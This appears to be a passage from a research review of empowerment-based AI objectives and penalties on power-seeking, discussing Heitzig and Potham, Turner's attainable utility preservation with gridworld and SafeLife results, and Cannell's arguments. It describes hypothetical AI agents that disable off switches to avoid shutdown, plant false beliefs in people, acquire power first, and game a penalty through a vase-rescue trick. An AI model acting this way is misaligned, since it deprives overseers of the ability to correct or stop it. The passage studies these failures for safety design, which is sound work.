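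Their treatment of the off switch is more worrying. In their example, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and a working pause button adds one more bit. The AI keeps the button working if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven, and this limit falls as the AI becomes more useful. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing that button would end its help for good.

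Even the threshold of one step in eleven appears too high. The calculation in their appendix raises the number of bits to a power, but the objective they define has the number of bits in the exponent, so each paused step lowers the objective far more. With ξ and the corresponding setting for time both at 1, an AI following the objective as defined would disable the pause button unless it expected to be paused for less than about one step in 1,000.

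Heitzig and Potham list other unwelcome possibilities. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. It might also do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than it gave people. All these predictions come from reasoning about small models, and the approach needs independent attempts to break it. The result also depends on how the designer lists the possible goals. If the list contains a hundred ways to arrange a garden and one way to vote, the AI will give far more weight to gardening than to voting.

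### Penalising the agent's own gains

A designer can also work on the agent's side and discourage it from changing its own abilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has an ordinary task with reward *R* and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing:

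$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a* in state *s*, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If there is only one auxiliary goal and the agent could score 100 on it after doing nothing, an action that raises this to 130 gets a penalty of 0.3λ, and so does one that lowers it to 70.

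Penalising losses protects things the designer forgot to mention. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every goal that involves the vase harder, including any the designer had in mind. Penalising gains also helps people keep control of the agent. An agent can do nothing once it is switched off, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

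The thesis tests this in five small grids. In each one, the agent could do its task with or without a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

An ordinary agent caused the first three. With the full penalty and random auxiliary goals, the agent avoided all five. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the off switch. When the penalty measured change from a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent collected its reward for rescuing the vase and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would have broken anyway. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because the shutdown was two steps away and the immediate change in ability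 was small. An agent that gained power slowly might escape the penalty for the same reason.

Turner and colleagues then tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building some patterns or removing others, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. In the hardest setting, where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% as much damage as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. When the task was to remove red cells, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the damage. When the researchers made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving.

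### Whether an assistant needs power of its own

An assistant that maximises human empowerment has no built-in reason to control anything itself, but it may have a strong instrumental one. Suppose it can either give a person 2 bits of empowerment at every step from now on, or spend ten steps acquiring machines and then give 4 bits at every step. If it maximises the total over the next 15 steps, it helps at once, because that gives 30 bits and acquiring the machines first gives 20. Over 100 steps, the totals are 200 and 360, so it acquires the machines first.

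Cannell accepts this. He expects altruistic and selfish AIs to behave almost identically at first, because even an altruistic AI would probably do best to start by improving itself. People could then not tell from an AI's early words or actions which kind they had built. He suggests looking inside the system or testing it in a simulated world, where the two kinds might start to behave differently sooner.

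The Empower coding assistant needs no power because it only finishes lines of text. A household robot would need some, at least a key to the house. A penalty on an assistant's own gains in power would discourage it from acquiring more, but it would be penalized for getting a key whether or not it needed one, so the designer would have to weigh limiting the assistant's power against empowering people. Heitzig and Potham suggest a different safeguard. The AI would plan as if it might fail at any moment, or even turn against people, which would give it a reason not to make them depend on it. Neither safeguard has been tested in a system that was also rewarded for empowering people.

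### Whose options count

Someone also has to tell the assistant whom to empower. For a coding assistant, this is the person typing. For a more capable system, Cannell says it depends on how broadly the system recognises agents, and that a broad definition could include animals, the dead or the Earth as a whole. He also says that an AI devoted to a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction.

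Heitzig and Potham treat everyone equally, but the result of their formula depends on the number of people. Four people with 3 bits each give a total *P* of 1, while two such people give 2. If the AI counted only the people alive at each moment, every birth would lower the total and every death would raise it. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind and leave them open. A designer could fix the list of people in advance and count the dead as having no power, but would then have to decide whether to include people not yet born.
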